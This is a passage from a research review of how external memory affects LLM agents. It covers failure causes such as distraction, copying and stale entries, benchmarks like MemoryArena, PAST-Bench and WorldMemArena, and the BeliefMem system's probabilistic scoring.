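However, better retrieval did not clearly lead to more repairs. Chen and colleagues' agent resolved 26 bugs when it received the correct episode as a phased document (the oracle version). It resolved 27 in the first run with the document the search chose, although the search was wrong for about a third of the bugs. The documents differed slightly, since the oracle version also included warnings and test commands. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the Supermemory store ranked the right episode first for only 23% of the bugs, but the agent using it resolved 30.3% of them,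 more than with Mem0.

To see what the agent did with its memory, Chen and colleagues counted the file paths and code names in the text it received. They then checked which of these appeared in its own writing or commands, leaving out names it had also used without memory.

| Form of the memory | Length in tokens | Names supplied | Names used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated summary | 380 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 3.4% |
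| Related transcript | 111,000 | 67.7 | 18.1 | 27.2% |
| Related summary | 390 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 45.7% |
| Related phased document | 540 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 64.7% |
| REM's retrieved document | 270 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 69.1% |

The share of names used tends to be higher for short documents made up largely of important names. The agent used more than twice as many names from the transcript as from REM's document, but did not resolve more bugs. Among agents given summaries or transcripts, successful runs used a slightly larger share of the names, but there was no such link among the versions of REM. Using a name also does not prove that the name helped.

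### Harm or chance?

An agent with memory sometimes fails a task that it had solved without memory. The memory may not be the cause, because agents also vary from run to run. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this variation with an agent that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. From eight sets of tasks, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, they selected the tasks that the agent had solved in at least two of three runs without memory. When the agent ran again without memory, it failed 9.7% of these tasks. With WikiTrace, the researchers' own memory system, it failed 4.5%.

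They also examined 355 failures with various memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and looked for the cause:

| Apparent cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible link to memory | 171 | 48% |
| The agent followed a wrong entry | 70 | 20% |
| The agent misused a valid entry | 45 | 13% |
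| The agent applied a valid entry where it did not fit | 41 | 12% |
| The agent followed one entry although the store held a better one | 28 | 8% |

By this count, valid entries contributed to at least 86 failures, or about a quarter. The classification is approximate, because the judge saw only the agent's written reasoning. It also doesn't explain why an agent misuses a valid entry. The evidence suggests four possible causes: distraction, copying, stale entries and displaced reasoning.

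### Distraction

Material in the prompt can take the agent's attention away from its task. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' tests with raw transcripts. With the related transcript, the agent took 50 turns on average instead of 70, but its weighted token use rose from 452,000 to 768,000. The number of patches (sets of code changes) that could not be applied to the project rose from 7 to 11. The agent seems to have explored the new bug less because it was reading about the old one. It still resolved 24 bugs, so the transcript wasted effort but did not reduce success.

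A small amount of irrelevant text seems harmless. The agent that received an unrelated summary ignored nearly all of it and did as well as the agent without memory.

The amount of relevant text may matter more for weaker models. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents write short guidelines from their own past episodes in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. A weak model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9% of 168 new tasks without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. The full set still helped, but the model completed about seven fewer tasks with it than with the selection. The researchers treat differences of fewer than five tasks as noise. They also compared the settings on the test tasks themselves, which favours the setting that scored best.

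These experiments show that more text can be worse than less. Attributing this to the model's attention is an inference, because none of the experiments measured attention.

### Copying

The evidence for copying is stronger. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. The researchers call this "experience following".

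Such a correlation could arise without copying, because similar tasks often have similar answers. The researchers therefore ran a control with the driving agent, keeping the retrieved examples the same but replacing the agent's recorded answers with correct ones. Performance was better from the start, so the errors in the examples had been affecting new answers. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between using recorded and corrected answers widened over time, because the agent copied errors, stored the results and retrieved them again. Errors can spread this way until they appear to confirm one another.

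The agent's accuracy on the health-record questions depended heavily on which attempts it stored. It answered 16.9% correctly with a fixed set of 100 examples, 13.0% when it added every attempt, and 38.9% when it added only attempts with correct answers.

A correct answer can still be a bad example for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting entries whose later uses had mostly gone badly. When the store admitted only correct answers, these deletions raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. The deleted entries tended to come from tasks that looked similar to later ones but needed different answers. In the 2026 version of the paper, they conclude that some "seemingly correct executions" have little value as experience or are even misleading.

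*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) shows how a correct procedure can mislead an agent on a longer task. In ALFWorld, the agent worked through 200 tasks of the form "put a bowl in the fridge", then 200 of the form "put a clean bowl in the fridge". Hu, Long and Wang compared its results on new cleaning tasks with those of an agent whose memory came only from cleaning tasks. One version stored complete trajectories, and the other stored about three pieces of general advice per episode. In the grid world BabyAI, the harder task was to find a particular object.

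| Environment and form of memory | No memory | Memory from the harder task only | Memory from the easier task, then the harder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, trajectories | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| ALFWorld, advice | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| BabyAI, trajectories | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| BabyAI, advice | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Memories of the easier task lowered success by 9.5 and 7.5 points when they were trajectories, which researchers call negative transfer, but raised it by 6.5 and 9 points when they were advice. In ALFWorld, the trajectories lowered success by 26 points on the 46 of 100 test tasks that the agent had failed without memory, and raised it by about 5 points on the rest.

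In one failure, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge and retrieved a successful episode that required no washing. It found a bowl on the dining table, reasoned that a bowl on a clean surface was probably clean, and put it straight in the fridge. The episode was correct for its own task but did not include washing, the one step that the new task added.

An agent can show "negative transfer" and still do better than it would without memory. In ALFWorld, the agent with mixed trajectories beat the agent without memory by 17 points and was nearly level with the agent that had mixed advice. Only the BabyAI agent with trajectories fell below its no-memory baseline, by three points. The study used one model, one pair of tasks per environment and two runs. Its store also included failed episodes, and the agent retrieved a single episode or set of advice by keyword search.

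The result may be compatible with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that keeping raw episodes was competitive with writing lessons from them, since the agent with memories of cleaning tasks alone did 15 points better with trajectories. Details seem to help when the next task needs the same steps and hurt when it needs different ones.

An agent can also follow written advice too literally. One guideline in Jayaram and colleagues' store was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. This rule came from several episodes, and it works if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned 5 items per page by default. When the agent received 5 items, it concluded that it had reached the last page and failed a task that it had solved without memory. The researchers rewrote the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit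 itself and continue until a page came back empty, and the agent solved the task again.

WikiTrace offers a more general remedy by linking each lesson to the episode it came from, which the agent can open if the lesson seems doubtful or lacks detail. Lee and colleagues found that the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. Failures traced to wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13. The agent with links also did better in runs where it never opened an old episode, so checking the source cannot be the whole explanation. The prompt that encouraged it to check may have made it more selective.

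### Stale entries

A correct memory can become false before the agent uses it. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) looked for such cases in a set of puzzle games without instructions. Each game has several levels, and a new level can change the layout, the objects and the condition for winning. The agent stored what it had learned in Python scripts and text notes.

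The most harmful error, which occurred in three runs of one game, came from a value that was correct on one level and wrong on the next. The agent eventually replaced the fixed value in the script with a parameter that it had to supply on each level. This keeps the general rule and forces the agent to check the part that may have changed.

More often, the agent avoided the problem by writing new scripts. Across seven runs, it abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. One of these scripts fixed the board at 19 by 19 squares, so it could not work on the next level, where the board was different. In its notes, however, the agent added corrections at the end without removing the old claims, and had to settle contradictions by going back to a complete log of the game.

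Wu and colleagues based these findings on the files that the agent left behind, so they have no matched runs without the stale values. Three of the runs, all with the strong model Claude Opus 5, cleared at least 179 of 183 levels, which suggests that stale entries lead such a model to make extra moves more than to lose games. The danger is plausible but untested in software repair. A stored fix may refer to code that developers have since changed, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how the stored memories age.

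### Displaced reasoning

The last possible cause is that a memory replaces better thinking the agent would have done alone. Chen and colleagues give this explanation for their results with five Claude models. The table shows how many of 99 bugs each model resolved.

| Model | No memory | Short document | Full REM | Document for the correct episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
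| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 42 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

The three weaker models gained or stayed level in these conditions, and the two strongest lost in all of them. Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4% with the short document. The strong models lost even with the correct document, so poor retrieval cannot be the only reason. Among the strong models, the cost per bug rose by 8% for Opus 4.8 and fell by only 1% for Sonnet 5.

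Each figure comes from a single run. The three memory conditions for a model also share one baseline, so if Opus 4.8 did unusually well without memory, all three would look harmful. Sonnet 4.5's runs without memory differed by up to three bugs. Opus 4.8's loss of eight bugs is larger than that, but Sonnet 5's loss of two with the short document is smaller.

The researchers suggest that a document that helps orient a weaker agent can distract a stronger one that would have found the bug anyway. They did not test this directly, for example by checking whether Opus 4.8 abandoned a correct line of thought after reading the document. Another possible explanation is that all the stored episodes came from Sonnet 4.5, so the strongest models were reading a weaker model's work, including any wrong fixes. Having each model read its own past episodes would help separate the two explanations.

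Jayaram and colleagues' agents did use their own experience, and their strong models did not lose. These are the shares of AppWorld tasks completed without guidelines and in the best setting tested:

| Model | No guidelines | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 55.4% |

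GPT-5.5's gain is about five tasks, at the edge of what the researchers consider noise, with no sign of a decline. The content of the memory may also matter, because their guidelines describe how to use apps that appear again in later tasks, whereas a REM document describes the repair of one bug.

Weaker models gained the most here, and ExpRAG's large gains on text games were also in weaker models. A strong model may be able to work out the same information from the raw context without a memory. But a model's strength alone doesn't predict how much it will benefit. In another comparison of memory systems, Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.5 gained the most from Mem0. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore recommends testing a memory system with the model that will use it.

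## Does good recall lead to good decisions?

Much of the published evidence for memory systems comes from tests that ask questions about long conversations, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a LoCoMo history averages about 16,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current model's context window. LongMemEval has 500 questions, with histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens.

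Convenience probably explains much of their popularity. Every system receives the same history, every question has a known answer, and nobody has to build a world that responds to actions. But because the history is fixed, the agent never chooses what to observe, and nothing happens after it answers. (Some newer tests generate questions from the agent's own play, which removes the first limitation but not the second.)

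In the kitchen with closed cabinets, an agent taking a question test would be given the log and asked which cabinet held the mug. An agent at work might be told only to make tea, and would have to realise that it needs a mug and has seen one before, then open the right cabinet. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *DolphinBench*, point out that the question in a conversation test shows that a fact must be retrieved, and often which one. They keep a task in their own benchmark only if an agent succeeds with the relevant history and fails without it. All three work for Mem0, which makes the memory store of that name.

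### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, built MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks in which the agent has to act on what it remembers. Each task is a chain of about seven subtasks on average, and each subtask takes place in its own session. There are four kinds of task:

- **Shopping (150 tasks).** The agent buys six products in order, and each must be compatible with earlier purchases.
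- **Group travel (270 tasks).** The agent plans a trip for one traveller after another. Later travellers refer to earlier plans, for example by asking for a hotel with a higher rating than Rebecca's.
- **Web search (221 tasks).** Each session adds a condition, and the final answer has to satisfy all of them.
- **Mathematics and physics (60 tasks).** The agent works through the intermediate results of a research paper, reusing earlier ones.

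In one shopping task, the agent had bought a soundbar described as "compact" and now needed a wall mount for a television. Under the instructions, compact soundbars were compatible with articulating mounts but not low-profile ones. An agent with the full history in its context window bought an articulating mount. An agent using BM25 keyword search retrieved the compatibility rules but not the purchase record, so it couldn't determine which rule applied and bought a low-profile mount.

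The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-5-mini as the agent's model.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| Embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| GraphRAG, a graph memory | 0% | 0% | 4% | 23% | 60% | 17% |
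| MemGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| ReasoningBank | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% | 35% | 12% |

He and colleagues contrast these results with the near-perfect scores that current memory systems reach on LoCoMo. Their results tables cover only the new tasks, so they don't show how much lower any one system scored than it did on LoCoMo.

External memory helped most in web search, where the record of a task averages 122,000 tokens. In shopping, the agent with the full history bought 58% of the individual products correctly, compared with 45% for Mem0 and 27% for ReasoningBank. Condensed entries can omit the exact product details that matter in shopping. The physics figures are less informative because there are only 20 problems, so each problem counts for five percentage points.

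The low completion rates partly reflect strict scoring. If an agent had an independent 58% chance of getting each product right, it would complete a set of six only about 4% of the time. No system completed a travel task, so that column can't show which memory is better.

To find out how much of the failure was due to memory, the researchers gave the agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks, with short summaries of how to reach them. Success rose by 1.6 percentage points in shopping, 5 in both travel and search, and 16 in mathematics. It was still 11% or lower in shopping, travel and search. Better memory would therefore have helped, but most of the failures had other causes.

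In the travel tasks, following a chain of references seems to be hard in itself. Even with the full history in its context window, the agent satisfied 48% of the requests that did not depend on another traveller's plan, 29% of those one step removed, and 15% of those four steps removed. These figures count only cases in which the agent had satisfied the earlier requests in the chain, so the decline can't come only from earlier mistakes carried forward.

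The overall pattern was the same with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent completed 13% of shopping tasks using the full history and 4% using embedding search, but it completed 6% of web search tasks using the full history and 27% using embedding search.

### Questions about an agent's own work

Other recent benchmarks keep the question format but replace conversations with records of agents at work. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has 2,496 questions about logs from six areas, including web browsing, software repair and games. Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% correctly with the history in its context window. Every existing memory system tested with the same model did worse. The best scored 46.1%, Mem0 21.0% and the weakest 12.3%. Only the paper's own system, which records causes and effects in a graph and can run keyword searches, did better than the model with the history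 in context, at 57.2%.

A smaller test in the grid world BabyAI separately measured the accuracy lost when memory systems convert log entries into their own format and when they search for them. The model answered 46% of questions correctly when given the original log entries that contained the answer. Accuracy fell to between 27% and 37% when four memory systems first converted those entries, and to between 20% and 26% when the systems also had to find them. For three of the four, conversion lowered accuracy more than search did.

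Wu and colleagues instead tested leaving the records unprocessed, storing up to 500 web-browsing trajectories, about 115 million tokens, as ordinary files. OpenAI's coding agent Codex searched the files and passed what it found to a small model, which answered 69.3% of the questions correctly. The best of the standard retrieval systems reached 48.5%. Codex used a stronger model, so the gap in accuracy is not due to the file format alone. It also took about three minutes per question, while the retrieval systems took less than a second.

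*EvoMemBench* compares keeping facts with revising them. On questions from LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32% with the raw text in its context window and 52% with Mem0. On questions about facts that later text had changed, the same model scored 65% with the raw text and 49% with Mem0. With A-MEM, its score rose from 32% to 51% on the first set and fell from 65% to 35% on the second. A memory system can therefore do well on a conversation test such as LongMemEval and still handle changing facts poorly.

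### The same agent with and without its saved state

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, measured the effect of memory by running each test episode twice. In one run, the agent could use the notes, skills and session records from earlier episodes, and in the other it could not. The prompt, tools, scoring and random seed stayed the same, and the context window was cleared between episodes. The benchmark has 204 episodes in 26 groups, covering four abilities:

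- applying a fact or preference from an earlier episode;
- repeating a procedure that the agent has learned;
- consulting information that the researchers put in the store before the first episode;
- using a corrected fact or rule instead of the old one.

The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for agents built on Hermes, a framework for personal assistants. The last four columns give the gain from saved state for each ability.

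| Model | Without saved state | With saved state | Facts | Procedures | Consulting the store | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
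| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

Saved state helped every model, including strong ones. Yet the gains from consulting the store were small, even though it held the right information from the start. Agents with access to the store scored between 0.66 and 0.71 on these tasks, which left plenty of room to improve. In the transcripts, the agents often acted without consulting it.

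The same problem appeared in other tasks. In one episode, an agent had learned that outside observers could appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the source notes. Later, a user asked it to share a note with "the people who should receive it". The agent sent the note to all four participants, including an outside observer, without checking its memory. A recall test would probably have missed this failure, because asking about the rule directly would have prompted the agent to look it up.

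Xue and colleagues tried blocking any answer that depended on the past until the agent had read from its memory. With MiniMax-M2.7, the score for consulting the store rose from 0.71 to 0.78, but the average over all four abilities fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The average gain from memory can rise even when the agent gets worse. Here it rose from 0.13 to 0.17 because the average score without saved state fell by more than the score with it.

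The effect of memory also depended on the framework. With the same MiniMax model, saved state raised the average by 0.13 in Hermes and lowered it by 0.08 in Agent-Zero. AI agents generated all the tasks and the researchers checked them, so they may be tidier than real users' requests.

### Separate scores for four stages

The matched runs show whether memory helped, but the researchers had to read transcripts to find out where it failed. *WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores each stage separately. Its 461 tasks include 15,595 images and 24,258 questions, and each task has about 18 sessions on average. In 38 of the tasks, an assistant follows a person's life or a long project through a series of conversations. The other 423 come from recorded agent trajectories in computer interfaces and simulated physical environments.

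For each session, annotations list the facts worth keeping, the facts that have changed, and distractors such as jokes or casual remarks that the system should not store. These make it possible to score four stages:

1. **Writing.** What share of the listed facts did the system write down, weighted by importance?
2. **Maintaining.** What happened when a fact changed? The system gets 1 point if it kept only the new version, 0.5 if it kept both, and 0 if it kept only the old one.
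3. **Retrieving.** What share of the evidence needed for a question appeared among the retrieved entries?
4. **Using.** What share of the questions did the system answer correctly, according to a language-model judge?

The fourth stage tests answers given at checkpoints, not actions, so the agent doesn't choose its observations here either, even when the record comes from a task in which another agent chose what to observe.

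The researchers tested ten designed memory systems, all with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. The table lists them by their final score.

| System | Writing | Maintaining | Retrieving | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 85.2% | 58.2% | 85.0% | 57.8% |
| A-MEM | 52.5% | 58.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 86.2% | 59.0% | 73.4% | 51.9% |
| M2A | 86.8% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| ViLoMem | 86.0% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 49.8% |
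| MIRIX | 64.8% | 57.0% | 61.9% | 44.5% |
| Omni-SimpleMem | 58.5% | 52.7% | 62.6% | 43.0% |
| SimpleMem | 78.8% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
| AUGUSTUS | 84.6% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 42.0% |
| UniversalRAG | 84.6% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 39.6% |

Writing down more of the right facts did not lead to better answers. M2A wrote down the most and came fourth in answering, while A-MEM wrote down the least and came second. Across the ten systems, the using score had a correlation of 0.87 with the retrieving score but only 0.01 with the writing score. For example, MemGPT and AUGUSTUS both wrote down about 85% of the facts, but MemGPT retrieved 85% of the evidence and AUGUSTUS only 57%, and MemGPT's answer accuracy was 16 percentage points higher.

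Ten systems are a small sample, and they differ in many ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that better retrieval caused the better answers. It also doesn't measure what is lost by storing text instead of images, which would take a controlled comparison of the two. MemGPT found 85% of the evidence but answered only 58% of the questions correctly, so good retrieval wasn't sufficient for correct answers.

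The maintaining scores are worse than they look. A system that adds every new fact and never removes an old one would score 50%. If u is the share of changed facts for which only the new version remains, and o is the share for which only the old one remains, the score is:

maintaining = u + ½(1 − u − o) = ½ + ½(u − o)

The best score, 59.0%, means only that clean replacements were 18 percentage points more common than missed updates. Liu and colleagues confirm that most systems add the new fact without removing the old one.

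Most systems also stored about three-quarters of the distractors. A-MEM was the exception. It rejected 59% of them, but it also rejected many useful facts, so its higher rejection rate doesn't by itself show that it was better at choosing what to store.

### Designed stores and memory that agents manage themselves

The researchers also tested two general-purpose agent programs, Codex and OpenClaw, which decide for themselves what to write and how to organise it. Their internal steps are hard to separate, so only the final stage was scored. For comparison, five models received the whole history in their context windows.

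| Memory | Model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | DeepSeek V4 | 69.1% |
| Full history | GPT-5.4-mini | 58.3% |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 51.7% |
| Full history | Qwen3.5 Plus | 51.1% |
| Full history | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% |
| Managed by Codex | GPT-5.4-nano | 53.6% |
| Managed by OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 | 50.3% |
| Managed by OpenClaw | GPT-5.4-nano | 48.3% |

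Codex beat eight of the ten designed systems, but not MemGPT or A-MEM. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-nano beat only five. If these agents used GPT-5.4-nano, the comparison is fair, because the designed systems used it too. However, the paper's text gives the agents' model as GPT-5.4, which is much stronger and would account for some of their advantage.

The comparison is cleaner for DeepSeek V4, which answered 69.1% of the questions correctly with the full history and 50.3% when OpenClaw managed its memory. OpenClaw lost information that the model could have used, though it may still be useful when a history no longer fits in the context window. Self-managed memory was also expensive to run and depended on the program around it.

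### An outdated fact, correctly stored and retrieved

Suppose a household agent learns in its second session that the mug is in cabinet 1. It moves the mug to cabinet 3 in the fifth session, but when a user asks for the mug in the eighth, it goes to cabinet 1. This would count as a wrong choice in a final score, but at least three different failures could cause it or a similar one. The stage scores below are for the fact that the mug moved.

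| What went wrong | Writing | Maintaining | Retrieving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never recorded the move | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cabinet 1 |
| It kept both locations, retrieved both and followed the old one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Cabinet 1 |
| It replaced the old location, but the search missed the new entry | 1 | 1 | 0 | A guess |

In the second case, the agent would pass a recall test that checks only whether the right fact is in the store or among the retrieved entries. The agent needs to remove the old location when it records the new one, or at least date both entries. Recording facts more reliably or searching the store more widely would not help.

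A score for the whole task could fail to reveal the failure at all. If the agent opens cabinet 1, finds it empty and then tries cabinet 3, it still delivers the mug, so the task counts as a success and the only sign of trouble is an extra step. The agent can't recover this way from an action that can't be undone, such as sending a private note to the wrong person.

Even a stage score can miss the problem if it compares wording too loosely. Besides the judged retrieval score in the table of ten systems, WorldMemArena has automatic scores that accept a retrieved entry if at least three-quarters of its words appear in the correct fact. The outdated entry "The mug is in cabinet 1" shares five of its six words with the correct fact, "The mug is in cabinet 3", so it could count as a correct retrieval.

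Similar failures occurred in PAST-Bench, where the Hermes agent often recorded a correction in one session but read an older file in the next and gave the outdated answer. Xue and colleagues added a step that overwrites the old value at the end of each episode. With MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the gain from memory on correction tasks from 0.12 to 0.16. Adding four other changes to how the agent reads and writes its memory raised it to 0.24, though results varied considerably between runs.

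Overwriting works only if the agent receives evidence of the change. If someone else moves the mug while the agent is in another room, the store will still give the mug's old location, and no other entry will contradict it.

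## How should memory record what the agent cannot be sure of?

A memory entry can be wrong from the start, even if every observation behind it was accurate. Suppose an agent calls an online service three times and every call times out. The service may be broken, or it may just be overloaded for a few minutes. The timeouts fit both explanations, but a typical store keeps a single conclusion, such as "the service is broken". In later sessions, the agent reads this entry and uses another service, so it never makes the call that could prove the entry wrong.

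In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this self-reinforcing error. They attribute it to storing only the most likely conclusion, which leaves the agent no reason to test the others. Updating the entry does not solve the problem, because one successful call changes "broken" to "working" and the next timeout changes it back. A lesson such as "avoid this service" is worse, because it leaves out the timeouts.

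An agent could avoid the error by recording only what it saw, such as "three calls timed out on Monday morning", but whoever reads the entry then has to interpret it each time. BeliefMem, Liao and colleagues' system, interprets the observation when it writes the entry but can keep several conclusions.

### Several conclusions, each with a score

BeliefMem works in five steps:

1. **Extracting.** A model reads a new observation and lists the conclusions it supports. Each concerns one attribute, such as the status of the service, and has a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the evidence.
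2. **Adding.** A new conclusion enters the store with this number as its score, p. The program raises it to 0.7 if it is lower and cuts it to 0.9 if it is higher.
3. **Merging.** If a later observation supports a stored conclusion with strength d, the program raises the score to p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), up to a maximum of 0.99.
4. **Contradicting.** If an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the program lowers the old conclusion's score to 0.25 and archives the earlier value.
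5. **Retrieving.** The program ranks attributes by their similarity to the current observation and by how recently they changed. For each attribute it selects, the agent sees up to four conclusions with their scores.

The formula in the third step is known as noisy-OR. It treats 1 − p as the chance that all the evidence so far is misleading, and multiplies this by the chance that the new evidence is misleading too. If "the service is broken" starts at 0.7 and each further timeout has a strength of 0.5, the remaining doubt halves every time:

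| Further timeouts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "broken" | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.99 |

The fifth update would give 0.991, so the cap applies.

Multiplying the doubts makes sense only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If all five timeouts had one cause, such as a busy minute at the service, the rule counts one piece of evidence five times. Bayes' rule avoids this if the agent knows how the observations arise. A broken service and an overloaded one would both keep timing out during that minute, so further timeouts would not change the probability of either.

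The inflated score can bring back the original fault. Suppose another call takes one step and a working service would save ten, so calling again is worthwhile if the service has more than a 10% chance of working. An agent that treats the score as the probability that the service is down would try again at 0.85 but give up at 0.925, after only two further timeouts. The cap prevents complete certainty, but this agent still has no reason to retry. The score also doesn't fall with time, although an old entry becomes less likely to appear in the agent's prompt.

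The drop to 0.25 has the opposite problem, because it ignores the strength of both the old and the new evidence. Suppose the conclusion "broken" has a score of 0.99. If the agent then receives a valid reply from the service, the conclusion is false and its score should be close to 0. If a source that is right nine times out of ten instead reports that the service works, Bayes' rule lowers the score only to about 0.92. BeliefMem sets it to 0.25 in both cases.

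When each observation supports only one conclusion, these rules always score the most recently supported conclusion highest. A store that overwrites old facts would hold the same conclusion, but here the agent can still see the alternatives, provided they were stored. In their printed extraction prompt, Liao and colleagues ask for 14 to 20 facts from a conversation, each with a score, but not for other explanations of the same event.

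### Results on ALFWorld

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem and several competing systems on the household game ALFWorld, with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B as the agent's model. Before testing, each system filled its store from the same 3,000 expert trajectories, except for a second version of BeliefMem that used only half of them.

| Memory | Familiar rooms | New rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
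| A-MEM | 25.0% | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| Mem0 | 38.6% | 41.0% | 39.8% |
| ReadAgent, which stores short summaries | 53.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| BeliefMem, half the data | 58.6% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| BeliefMem, all the data | 63.6% | 53.8% | 58.7% |

With all the data, BeliefMem did better in familiar rooms but worse in new ones, where it scored just below ReadAgent. The researchers suggest that a larger store makes the agent rely too much on rooms it already has records of, though they did not test this. Chance could also explain the result, since stores made from 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500 trajectories all scored between 50.8% and 54.5% in new rooms, and the 61.2% at 1,500 is the exception. Three of the six store sizes did worse than ReadAgent on average across both kinds of room.

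The researchers tested what the probabilities contributed by removing them in two ways. The table also includes F1 scores on LoCoMo, the test with questions about long conversations.

| Version | ALFWorld success | LoCoMo F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest conclusion kept | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| All conclusions kept, scores hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Full BeliefMem | 59.9% | 42.4 |

The version with one conclusion did little better on ALFWorld than an agent without memory. It also did far worse than ReadAgent, which stores no probabilities either, so a lack of probabilities cannot be the main reason for its poor result. Comparing the versions with hidden and visible scores is more informative, because both store the same conclusions. Showing the scores raised the success rate on ALFWorld by 8 percentage points, or 22 more successes in 274 tasks.

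These results do not show whether BeliefMem prevents self-reinforcing error. The stores came from expert trajectories and were complete before testing began, so the agent had no chance to write a false conclusion and then avoid the evidence against it.

A separate test on ALFWorld came closer. The researchers selected 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked high and the right one did not appear among the retrieved entries. They then updated the store ten times with a mix of correct and misleading observations. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a store with single conclusions, and needed 4.75 updates on average. However, the researchers supplied the observations. In the online service example, this would be like making the agent call the service again, which the error stops it from doing.

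Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are a model's stated confidence and are not calibrated. If they were calibrated, about 90% of the conclusions with a score of 0.9 would be true. In a test on 211 LoCoMo questions, the true conclusion eventually had the highest score in 87.7% of cases. This supports using the scores to rank conclusions, but not using them as probabilities when deciding, for example, whether to call the service again.

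### Probabilities that add up to one

BeliefMem's scores for an attribute need not add up to 1, and it stores a conclusion only if some observation has supported it. This is a weakness when an agent searches by elimination. In the kitchen with three closed cabinets, finding A empty makes it more likely that the object is in B and more likely that it is in C, although the agent has not looked inside either. BeliefMem might have no entry for B or C whose score it could raise.

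The object-location belief that Kumar and colleagues built for ALFWorld does make this adjustment. The agent can ask "where is the mug" and get a list of the remaining places, with the most likely first.

Kumar and colleagues contrast such queries with simulation, in which an agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it took an action. In their example, a car is about to change lanes. A simulation may produce several futures in which the change is safe, even though nobody has checked the blind spot. Even if the futures differ, the driver cannot easily tell whether the differences come from ignorance about the present or from later chance events. Asking directly about the blind spot would show that the driver should look first. Looking is an "epistemic" action, which an agent takes mainly to gain information. Another example is calling a service again when it may have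 recovered.

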